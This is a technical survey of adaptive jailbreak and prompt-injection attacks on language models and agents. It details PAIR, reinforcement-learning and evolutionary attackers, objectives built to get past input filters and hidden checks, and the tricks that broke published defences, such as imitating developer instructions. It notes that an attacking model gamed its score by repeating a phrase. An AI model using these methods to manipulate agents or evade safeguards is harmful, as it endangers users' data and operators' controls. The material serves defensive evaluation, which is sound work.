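Attackers who see only the model's replies can instead use PAIR, a method from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) in which one language model attacks another. The attacking model receives the goal and writes a prompt. The target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacking model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, assesses what went wrong and writes another prompt. The attacking model sees all its earlier attempts, while the target sees each prompt as a new conversation.

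PAIR can run many of these conversations in parallel. Chao and colleagues generally used 30 conversations of up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries per goal. They found that many short conversations worked well, which suggests that starting afresh often helped more than revising a poor attempt again.

The attacking model in PAIR doesn't change from one goal to the next. With reinforcement learning, the attacker trains the model on the results of its attacks, so that it gets better at attacking a particular defence. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the model makes five attempts per session, receiving the defended model's output and a score after each. The session's score is that of its best attempt. After 32 sessions on the same case, a training algorithm adjusts the attacking model's weights to make the approaches that scored well more likely.

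These attacks can improve suddenly. Against Data Sentinel, a defence that asks a detector to repeat a secret key, the early attempts all failed and the score barely moved. Midway through training, the attacking model found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a precise attack. Testers who had stopped before then would have concluded that the defence held.

Evolutionary search improves a pool of texts without changing the attacking model's weights. At each step, a program picks both strong and random earlier attempts from the pool and gives them to a language model, the mutator, along with their scores and the target's responses. The mutator writes new versions, which the attacker tests and adds to the pool. Nasr and colleagues had the mutator write eight versions per step. To stop near-copies of one good text from filling the pool, their program grouped texts by length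 and diversity and kept the best in each group.

Scoring was the hard part, because a score that recorded only success or failure would have rated every failed text the same and reduced the search to guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another language model read the target's response and rate the attempt from 1 to 10, and they gave the mutator both the rating and the response. They tried two evolutionary algorithms and doubt that the choice between them matters much. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed, and results varied a lot between runs, so several separate runs would probably find more than a single long run would.

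### Human testers

People follow the same loop, but they can change their whole approach after one revealing reply. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to encounter while it worked, then watched its reasoning and actions. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens submitted, so participants had reason to keep looking for shorter and different attacks after their first success.

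In the competition reported earlier, participants collectively succeeded in every scenario and the automated search succeeded in 69%. This comparison overstates how strong the participants were individually, because many people attempted each scenario while the search got a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios in the comparison. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. However, the participants did not know which defences they might be facing, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details.

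The developers of a defence often know best where it is weak, so Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time attacking it by hand. Developers can also publish the code and a simple interface to make it easier for others to attack the defence.

Which method to use depends on the attacker's access and on the kind of system under test:

| Method | Access needed | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy word substitution | Scores for each label | Text classifiers, especially with long inputs or few queries |
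| Greedy coordinate gradient | Model weights | Open-weight models, if the threat model permits unreadable text |
| BEAST | Token probabilities | Systems that block unreadable text |
| PAIR | Replies only | A quick first test of a chat model |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies, plus the means to train an attacking model | Unusual defences that may need a very specific attack |
| Evolutionary search | Replies only | Agents and filtered systems, where several kinds of attack might work |
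| Human testers | The normal user interface, ideally with a description of the defence | Complex systems, and any defence that automated attacks have failed to break |

### Including the filter in the score

All these methods optimise a score, so the score has to be computed on the complete defended model. If a filter screens the model's input, an attack succeeds only when the filter lets the text through and the model then does what the attacker wants. A search that ignores the filter may use all its steps improving texts that the filter blocks.

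Imagine a filter that blocks any text it scores above 0.50. Text A would get a harmful reply 90% of the time, but its filter score is 0.95. Text B scores only 0.10 on the filter but would get a harmful reply just 20% of the time. Text C scores 0.45 on the filter and would get a harmful reply 60% of the time. A search that considered only the model would choose A, which never gets through, and one that considered only the filter would choose B. A joint objective chooses C:

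J(x′) = P(harmful reply | x′) − λ · max(0, g(x′) − τ)

P is the chance of a harmful reply if the text reaches the model, g is the filter's score and τ is its threshold, here 0.50. The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalises a filter score above the threshold. With λ = 2, the objective is 0.90 − 2 × 0.45 = 0 for text A, 0.20 for B and 0.60 for C.

The penalty lets the search start from a text that the filter blocks and move gradually towards one that it passes. If every blocked text scored zero instead, a text just over the threshold would look no better than one far over it. The penalty's weight may need adjusting, because the search settles on blocked texts if the weight is too small and on harmless ones if it is too large. A filter on the model's replies needs a similar term, based on the filter's score for the reply.

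Nasr and colleagues did something similar in words, giving the mutator the filter's confidence score and verdict along with the agent's response. Real attackers may see only a stock refusal, without knowing whether it came from the filter or the model. Testers who provide the filter's score are therefore testing against a better-informed attacker and should say so in the threat model.

### Averaging over a random defence

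Some defences treat the same input differently each time, as RA-LLM does by randomly dropping parts of the prompt. A chat model's replies also vary if it samples its words. One successful run might therefore be luck, and a search that relies on it can discard a better candidate.

Suppose one text succeeds 60% of the time and another 30%. If the attacker tries each once, the better text scores higher only 42% of the time. The two tie 46% of the time, and the worse text scores higher 12% of the time. With ten tries each, the better text scores higher about 88% of the time. The attacker should therefore score candidates by their average result over several runs, with new random choices in each, even though this multiplies the number of queries.

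Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, use an average score for a related reason. Their attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry to steal private information from a user of Gemini, Google's language model, but can't know the user's earlier conversation or the information itself. So at each step, the attack averages a candidate's score over 25 to 50 invented conversations, chosen at random to keep the text from becoming too specialised. The final test uses 500 other conversations that were not used in the search.

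### Why replayed attacks are not enough

Replaying texts that succeeded against the undefended model is a static attack, however much searching it took to find them. It saves compute, because the search runs only once and the same texts can be tried on each new defence. If the texts still work, the defence has failed. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that the defence is robust, because the search was not run against the defence and so did not select for texts that evade it.

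Attacks written for a different model have the same problem. When Ehghaghi and colleagues replayed GCG suffixes written against one open-weight model on another, the suffixes succeeded 15% of the time. When they ran GCG directly on nine models, it succeeded in 31% to 100% of cases. Searching longer on a different model doesn't necessarily help. Zou and colleagues took suffixes from successive stages of a search and replayed them on other models. Success rose during the first half of the search and then began to drop, even though the loss on the original models was still decreasing.

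*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared fixed injections with six attacks that revised their texts against the defended agent. On one of the two models tested, the highest success rate against each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for the fixed injections and 41.8% for the revised ones. The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the others on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

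Saved texts are still good starting points. A tester can include them in the first batch of candidates and let the search revise them against the defended model, run with the same system prompt, filters and settings that users will encounter.

### Rewriting the objective for the defence

Even a search on the complete defended model can pursue the wrong goal. GCG tries to make an agreeing opening more likely, whatever the defence. Zou and colleagues had good reasons to choose this objective, since a harmful request has too many possible answers to target just one, and an agreeing opening can be adapted to any request. But a defence can stop an agreeing opening from leading to harm. If a model learns to begin by agreeing and then refuse, or if a filter checks the finished reply, the loss can keep falling even though the attack still fails.

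An adaptive attacker starts from what the defence measures. He et al. describe many prompt-injection defences as decisions based on certain features of the incoming text, such as its wording or its effect on the model. The attacker needs a text that still achieves the goal but lacks the features that would make the defence block it. The attack objective therefore has two parts, one for the goal and one for the features the defence measures.

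To attack Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues needed the main model to do the attacker's task while the detector still repeated its secret key, as it would for a clean input. They added the perplexity of the attacker's desired output in the main model to 1.5 times the perplexity of the key in the detector, and searched for texts that made the total low. An attack on MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares its actions, would need a different objective, because the attacker wants the harmful action to appear in the real run but not in the summarising run. Nasr and colleagues also gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the method section of the paper describing each defence, so that it could devise its own approach.

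*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) applies the same principle to systems with several defences. Some of these defences had originally been tested only against a gradient search for a suffix, with no constraint on fluency. The paper retests each of them with a search for fluent text that optimises the quantity the defence computes. It reports one exception, a defence that could not be retested this way within the budget.

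Sometimes an attack needs a new objective because of the attacker's goal rather than the defence. In a jailbreak, a judge can rate a reply as partly harmful, which shows that the search is getting closer. Shi and colleagues found such ratings useless for stealing data through an agent, because the agent either made the function call containing the private information or didn't. They instead used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's response into the desired function call. A call to the right function without the private information then scores better than an unrelated reply, which gives the search a measure of partial progress.

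Any such score only approximates success, so a search may improve it without producing a working attack. Against StruQ, the attacking model that Nasr and colleagues trained began repeating a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score but showed nothing about the defence, so the team checked all their successful attacks by hand. Shi and colleagues use edit distance only to guide the search, and count an attack as successful only if Gemini makes the function call with the user's private information in it.

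## What happened when published defences were attacked again

Nasr and colleagues released their attacks on twelve defences in October 2025 and presented the work at USENIX Security 2026. For each defence, they largely kept the original test but replaced the attack with the method they thought most likely to work.

Eight of the defences faced an evolutionary search on 80 test cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks and comes across instructions planted in messages and files. The other four faced an attacking model that improved through reinforcement learning. One of these four, RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, also faced GCG, a gradient-based search.

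The AgentDojo rates in the table are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exception is MetaSecAlign, which is a version of Llama with extra training against injections. "Before" is the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack or, for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel, the result their developers reported. It is blank for three defences that the team tested on other benchmarks.

| Defence | Type | New attack | Before | After |
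|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt text | Evolutionary search | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt text | Evolutionary search | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt text | Reinforcement learning; GCG | | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Evolutionary search | 2% | 96% |
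| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Evolutionary search | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Evolutionary search | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Evolutionary search | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Evolutionary search | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Reinforcement learning | Near 0% | 100% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Evolutionary search | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but the search still succeeded in 71% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 49% to 64% with three other models. Gemini completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence and only 39% with PIGuard. It is unclear whether PIGuard would resist even this well at a setting that let Gemini complete more of them.

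The "before" figures depend heavily on the underlying model. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so any defence would have got a perfect score in a static test on that model. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against the same model without a defence. Excluding GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting did best against the fixed attack with MetaSecAlign as the underlying model, where the attack succeeded 1% of the time. But the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone, and the search succeeded 99% of the time against the two combined.

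Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank defences. The 100% for Circuit Breakers is the share of requests for harmful content that the model answered, while the 90% for Model Armor is the share of cases in which an agent carried out a planted instruction. The attacks and test cases also differ.

The human contest led to the same conclusion, as participants collectively beat every scenario. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON, so none of these defences failed only because of a single lucky attack.

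### Why the attacks worked

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the texts their search found. The successful texts used familiar tricks that happened to suit the defence. Against Prompt Sandwiching, for example, the texts presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request at the end did not stop this, because the agent took the extra step to fulfil that request.

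Most successful attacks on StruQ and MetaSecAlign imitated the developer's instructions. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the model's task from judging a text's sentiment to labelling it as spam or normal. The model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

Seven months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar failures in eight defences for agents. In half of the 100 test cases, the planted instructions told the agent to do something directly harmful, such as making a payment. In the other half, they told it to steal private data. One agent ran on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama3-8B, both small open-weight models. The attacker had full access to the agents and the defences.

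Zhan and colleagues adapted GCG to each defence. Where a detector screened the incoming text, they also optimised the text to look harmless to the detector. Another defence paraphrases incoming text to break up optimised strings, so they searched for text that the paraphraser would turn into a working attack. All the adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time. One detector caught 61% of the original injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

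Without any defence, the original injections succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. The adapted attacks did far better against defended Llama agents than the original ones did against the undefended Llama agent, which shows how weak the original attacks were. The main comparison doesn't include optimised attacks on undefended agents, so it shows that the defences failed, but not how much protection each one still gave.

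### Separating knowledge from persistence

A new attack on an old defence usually differs from the original test in several ways. The attacker may know the defence, learn from its replies, make more attempts or run a better search. Two experiments from 2026 help separate the effects of these changes.

In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) isolated the effect of an attacker knowing the defence. Their defence estimates which opening words tend to lead to a harmful reply and makes the model less likely to start with them. They rewrote each of 100 harmful requests in nine fixed ways, such as putting it in the past tense or encoding it. For each request, they selected the rewrite most dangerous against the undefended model and, separately, the one most dangerous with the defence on.

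They then compared the two selections on the defended model. On Google's Gemma 3, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was 57% when they selected for the undefended model and 87% when they selected for the defended one. On Gemma 4, the figures were 48% and 64%. Both selections came from the same nine rewrites, so the difference comes entirely from taking the defence into account.

On a third model, Qwen 3.8, the figures were 3.7% and 4.4%. Knowing the defence does little to help an attacker who has no attack that works against it. Zhou and Wang's defence is also a diagnostic tool that samples many trial replies for each prompt, so no company would deploy it in this form.

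Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, isolated how much an attacker gains by learning from the defender's replies. Their benchmark, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios. In one, the defender scores vendors for an audit and the attacker tries to get a particular vendor a high score. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the defender began each round with no memory of earlier ones.

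Attacks succeeded in the first round in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. Some of that rise could have come from having 15 chances, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 when it had the same number of attempts but couldn't see that history.

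Attacks developed this way are often specific to their target. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences, 67% worked again on their original target and 12% worked on the other models.

The gap between fixed and revised attacks can be much larger. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven agents on 1,024 tasks involving web content. The original injections succeeded 0.5% to 4% of the time. After up to 64 attempts at revising each one, the success rates were 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five agents. Sonnet 5 was much easier to trick into giving a wrong answer (41%) than into changing something in an application (8%), so its overall rate combines attacks with quite different consequences.

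### Checks that run outside the model

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a chat model whose system prompt contained three secrets, including an access token. They compared nine configurations, one with no defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both attacker and defender, with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and used the best of them, along with the defender's replies, to write the next ten.

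After 25 rounds, most of the defences had leaked something, but none had leaked everything. Deep and colleagues then ran the attacks for up to 500 rounds, stopping early if a reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for the severity of its leak. Input screening reached that score in round 39, a list of security rules in round 49, and tags around the user's text in round 84. Telling the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's lasted until round 247, and repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt lasted until round 277.

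The only configurations that never leaked were those with an output filter, which is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Used alone, the filter had no recorded leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, conclude that code outside the model must enforce security limits.

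Their result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the program that scored the leaks searched for exact matches with the system prompt, and the filter blocks those same matches. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks would miss a reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter.

The other defences also did better together than the headline result suggests. With every defence except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. Each secret adds 0.30 to the score, so by the study's measure none of those replies contained a secret.

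Attacks that target outside checks directly would give better evidence for them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports such a test of Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with rules enforced outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack designed for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the Progent attack was a single hand-written template, and the paper calls the contrast with defences inside the model only suggestive.

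Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defences, including CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Text it reads later cannot add a step to the plan, so most of the team's attacks would certainly have failed. The design is an exception to the pattern of broken defences, but such agents can do only a limited range of tasks, because many tasks require choosing the next step based on what the agent has just read.

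### Several safeguards together

Nasr and colleagues mainly tested defences one at a time, but companies often combine them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tests seven safeguards, first separately and then together, on two older open-weight models. With no safeguard on Vicuna-7B, an evolutionary search got harmful answers to 74% of requests. Five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference. A sixth, which sends the model several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote, lowered the rate to 65%.

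The seventh safeguard, a guard model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, lowered the evolutionary search's success rate to 3%. But attacks got past the guard 19% of the time when a language model rewrote the requests. The rewriting attack tried only 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the evolutionary search, and was much less successful than that search against every other safeguard. The evolutionary search surrounded each request with stock sentences, which the guard flagged as a jailbreak attempt, while the language model changed the request itself into something the guard classified as harmless. A developer who ran only the evolutionary search would have greatly overestimated the guard's robustness.

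Testing the safeguards separately also made the combined system look more robust than it was. When the six safeguards other than the guard were attacked one at a time, all six failed on the same 47% of requests, so a developer might expect a stack of those six to fail on about that many. An attack on the six together succeeded on 57%. With the guard added, the stack let through only 2%, but it also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the model alone.

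### Recent models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or putting it in a role-play template, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A tree search, in which an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5.

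These rates have different denominators because Franco counted each of the six disguises as a separate attempt but a whole tree search as one. Even if every successful disguise had worked on a different request, the disguises would have succeeded on only about 1% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, still far below the tree search's rates.

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 is less clear. Across the tree search and a second type of attack, Fable 5 replied to only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When either model replied during the tree search, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time. Not replying protects against attacks, but attack results alone can't show whether Fable 5 also fails to answer harmless questions.

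Franco later added Fable 5.1, and the contrast between fixed and iterative attacks was less clear there. A single persuasive rewrite of each request, made without feedback from the model, succeeded 7.6% of the time, close to the 8.8% for tree search. Such rewrites had succeeded only 0.4% of the time against Fable 5. The comparison between versions is imperfect because a newer model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1. Still, an attack can do well without revision if it suits the request and reads like ordinary language.

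Prompt injection remains a problem for the newest models. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in a November comparison, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

### What a broken defence may still be worth

A near-zero success rate from fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defence is robust, and this holds across different models, attackers and research teams. How badly a defence fails is much less certain. When He and colleagues attacked PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on smaller models, with texts they revised against each defence, they succeeded at most 50% of the time, compared with 71%, 89% and 96% in the table.

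A defence that was broken may still have made the attack harder. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and say they wanted to find out whether the defences were effective, not how hard they were to break, but some of their figures do indicate difficulty. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find a working attack with no defence, 14 with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard, excluding cases where it never succeeded. An automated attacker can easily send 46 queries, but the extra attempts may matter if the operator watches for repeated failures and closes the account.

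Some defences helped on one model and not on others. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, a drop too large to attribute to chance with 80 cases. It made almost no difference on the other three models.

The human contest gives a rougher measure of how much harder the defences made attacks. For five of the defences, contestants attacked the same scenario with and without the defence. MELON reduced the share of successful submissions on five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. With the Protect AI Detector, the share didn't fall on any model, and on one it rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. The filter itself is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. Contestants earned more points for shorter texts, so many probably resubmitted trimmed versions of an attack that already worked, which would have raised the success rate.

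A simple defence can stop one kind of attack and have no effect on another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. They fell from 13 of 45 to none when the attacker forged an update to a paper's review scores, but stayed at 18 of 45 when the attacker tried to extract a password.

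## Choosing the attack budget and reading the curve

Suppose someone asks two chat models to write a defamatory article. One complies at once and the other on the tenth attempt. Both have an attack success rate of 100% if the attacker may make ten attempts, but the second model's rate is 0% if the limit is five. Ehghaghi and colleagues use a similar pair of models to argue that a success rate means little unless we know how much effort the attack took.

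### Plotting success against effort

A single test can give the success rate at many budgets. Testers run the attack on each case up to the largest budget they can afford, and record how much they had spent when each case first fell. The success rate at a budget b is then:

R(b) = (cases that fell at a cost of b or less) / (all cases)

If the attack succeeds on 4 of 40 cases at the first attempt, 12 within ten attempts and 22 within a hundred, the curve passes through 10%, 30% and 55%. The curve is cumulative, so it can level off but never fall. Spacing the horizontal axis in factors of ten keeps the early attempts readable. The left end of the curve may understate how often an attacker who planned for only ten attempts would succeed, because an attack designed for 200 may use its first few to explore.

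The horizontal axis should measure whatever limits the attacker in the threat model. Queries are a good unit for a hosted chatbot, where the attacker pays for each message and the operator can count them. Computation is a good unit for open-weight models, which attackers run on their own machines. "Attempts" and "steps" need definitions, because one step of GCG, which uses gradients to search for an adversarial suffix, can involve running the model hundreds of times.

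Hours are a good unit for human testers' attack budgets, and developers have used them to report tests of Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against jailbreaks. Reporting both hours and requests is better, because hours indicate how much thought went into the attack and requests indicate how much activity an operator could have noticed. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the document of test results published with the model), Anthropic reports that an outside firm spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain working software exploits. The firm got none from Fable 5.1 alone.

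### A formula for repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63.4% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. Under that assumption, a defence that stops 99% of attempts offers little protection against someone who can make 500.

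An attacker's success rate can rise sharply with the number of attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade planted instructions where the model would see them while operating a computer through its graphical interface. When the model used extended thinking, which means reasoning at length before acting, and had no additional safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts per goal, Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals.

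For p = 17.8%, the formula predicts a 79% attack success rate after eight attempts. After 200 attempts, it predicts a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup> that the attack has not yet achieved a given goal, but in fact it had failed on more than a fifth of the goals.

### Why real curves flatten

The formula assumes that every case is equally hard. If each attempt instead has a 40% chance of succeeding on half the cases and no chance on the other half, the average success rate per attempt is 20%, and the formula predicts 89% success after ten attempts. The true figure is just under 50%, and another thousand attempts would barely raise it, because ten are enough to break nearly all the cases that can be broken.

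If case i falls with probability p<sub>i</sub> on each attempt, the correct curve is an average of separate curves:

R(k) = average over i of [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>k</sup>] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)<sup>k</sup>

Here p̄ is the average of the p<sub>i</sub>. The inequality holds because raising a case's p from 0% to 10% increases its chance of being broken within k attempts by more than raising it from 40% to 50% does. For a given average, uneven difficulty therefore lowers the curve at every k above 1.

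Every 200-attempt rate in the computer-use test is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that Shade had 14 goals and achieved 11 of them to reach 78.6%. With so few goals, the uncertainty range around that rate runs from about 52% to 92%. Shade might also achieve the remaining three goals with more attempts. If an attack on a goal succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, there is an 82% chance that 200 attempts would all fail.

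Real attempts also influence each other. An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, as in the control experiment by Jain and colleagues, where attackers succeeded only when they could see their earlier attempts. An attacker who keeps sending near-copies of a failed text will succeed less often than predicted. Shade refines its attacks, which should raise its curve, so the differences in difficulty, perhaps along with some repetition, must have been large enough to outweigh the effect of refinement.

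Anthropic's two cards include enough figures to test the formula further. In the browser test, an attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. In the coding test, Shade had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. All rows are for models with extended thinking, and only the row marked "with safeguards" includes protections specific to prompt injection.

| Test | Attempts | Success per attempt | Formula's prediction | Reported success |
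|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 9.7% | 100% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 10 | 6.4% | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 10 | 0.29% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 200 | 9.26% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 2.68% | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 200 | 0.3% | 45% | 17.5% |

The prediction is close only when attempts are few and rarely succeed. In that range, almost no case would be broken by more than one attempt, so the success rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, whether or not the cases differ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a news report on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, gives three points on one curve: 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts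 38% at ten attempts, close to the reported figure, but 99% at a hundred, well above the reported 63%.

Testers who keep results for each case don't need the average. Suppose they make n attempts on a case, none building on another, and c succeed. The chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a success is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 200 attempts succeeded, for example, a random 100 of them would include a success about 75% of the time. Averaging this chance over the cases gives the curve up to k = n, without assuming that the cases are equally hard.

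To extend the curve beyond n attempts, testers have to run more attempts. If a claim concerns the worst case, they should keep multiplying the budget by three or ten until doing so barely raises the attack success rate in several separate runs. Even then, a flat curve is only moderate evidence of robustness, because some attacks succeed late, including those on Data Sentinel and on Deep and colleagues' prompt defences.

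### What 200 attempts change in a system card

A safeguard tends to look better at one attempt than at 200. In the computer-use test, Anthropic's safeguards reduced Opus 4.6's attack success rate by 46% for single attempts and by 27% over 200. In the coding test, detectors that look for injected instructions cut the success rate of single attempts on Fable 5.1 by 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05%, but cut the number of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once by 42%, from 31 to 18. A company worried about a single opportunistic injection should look at the per-attempt rates, rather than the share of scenarios, which matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

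Differences between models shrink in the same way. Single attempts succeeded about three and a half times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 5, but Shade broke 31 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 27 on Opus 5. Sonnet 5 was far more robust than either, with seven scenarios broken.

Anthropic considers these tests harsher than real conditions. Shade had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the deployment and risks detection with each attempt. But Shade had trained against earlier Claude models, and Gray Swan ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might have done better.

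The September card also includes a benchmark built from 1,804 saved attacks that had worked on several models. Fable 5.1 did best on it, with an attack success rate of 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at fifteen, compared with 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Opus 5. The order was reversed in the coding test. Both the tasks and the attacks differed, so the reversal has more than one possible cause, but a buyer who saw only the benchmark would have chosen the model that did worse against Shade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

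### How success grows with computation

Howe and colleagues measured attack success across wide ranges of model size and attacker computation. They used ten Pythia models, which had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (weights) after conversion into classifiers, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of one task.

Howe and colleagues tested the Pythia models on six tasks. Four were identifying spam, judging whether IMDB film reviews were positive, and predicting which of two chat replies people had rated as more helpful or, separately, more harmless. The other two were artificial tasks, checking whether two passwords matched and whether one word was longer than another. They tested Qwen2.5 on the first four tasks, and also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. All three attacks (GCG, BEAST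 and the random-token baseline) added text at the end of the input.

Without training against attacks, larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one more than 50 times smaller, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. The chat models became steadily harder to attack with size, perhaps because they had already been through safety training.

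Increasing attack computation had a much more regular effect, raising the success rate smoothly for every model size and attack, with or without defensive training. Howe and colleagues plotted the log odds of success, log[R/(1 − R)], against computation on a logarithmic scale. A straight line means each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the odds by the same amount. If the odds tripled each time, for example, a success rate of 10% would become 25% and then 50%. Smooth growth lets testers extend a curve a little beyond the largest budget they can run, though this extrapolation is riskier outside classifiers because curves for agents have shown flattening and sudden jumps.

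The results depended on the unit used to measure the attack budget. Larger Pythia models took more attack steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. In both families, larger models always took more total operations to attack, because the attacker has to run them.

Howe and colleagues defended the models with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and later rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on unattacked texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more computation overall, because each round required more.

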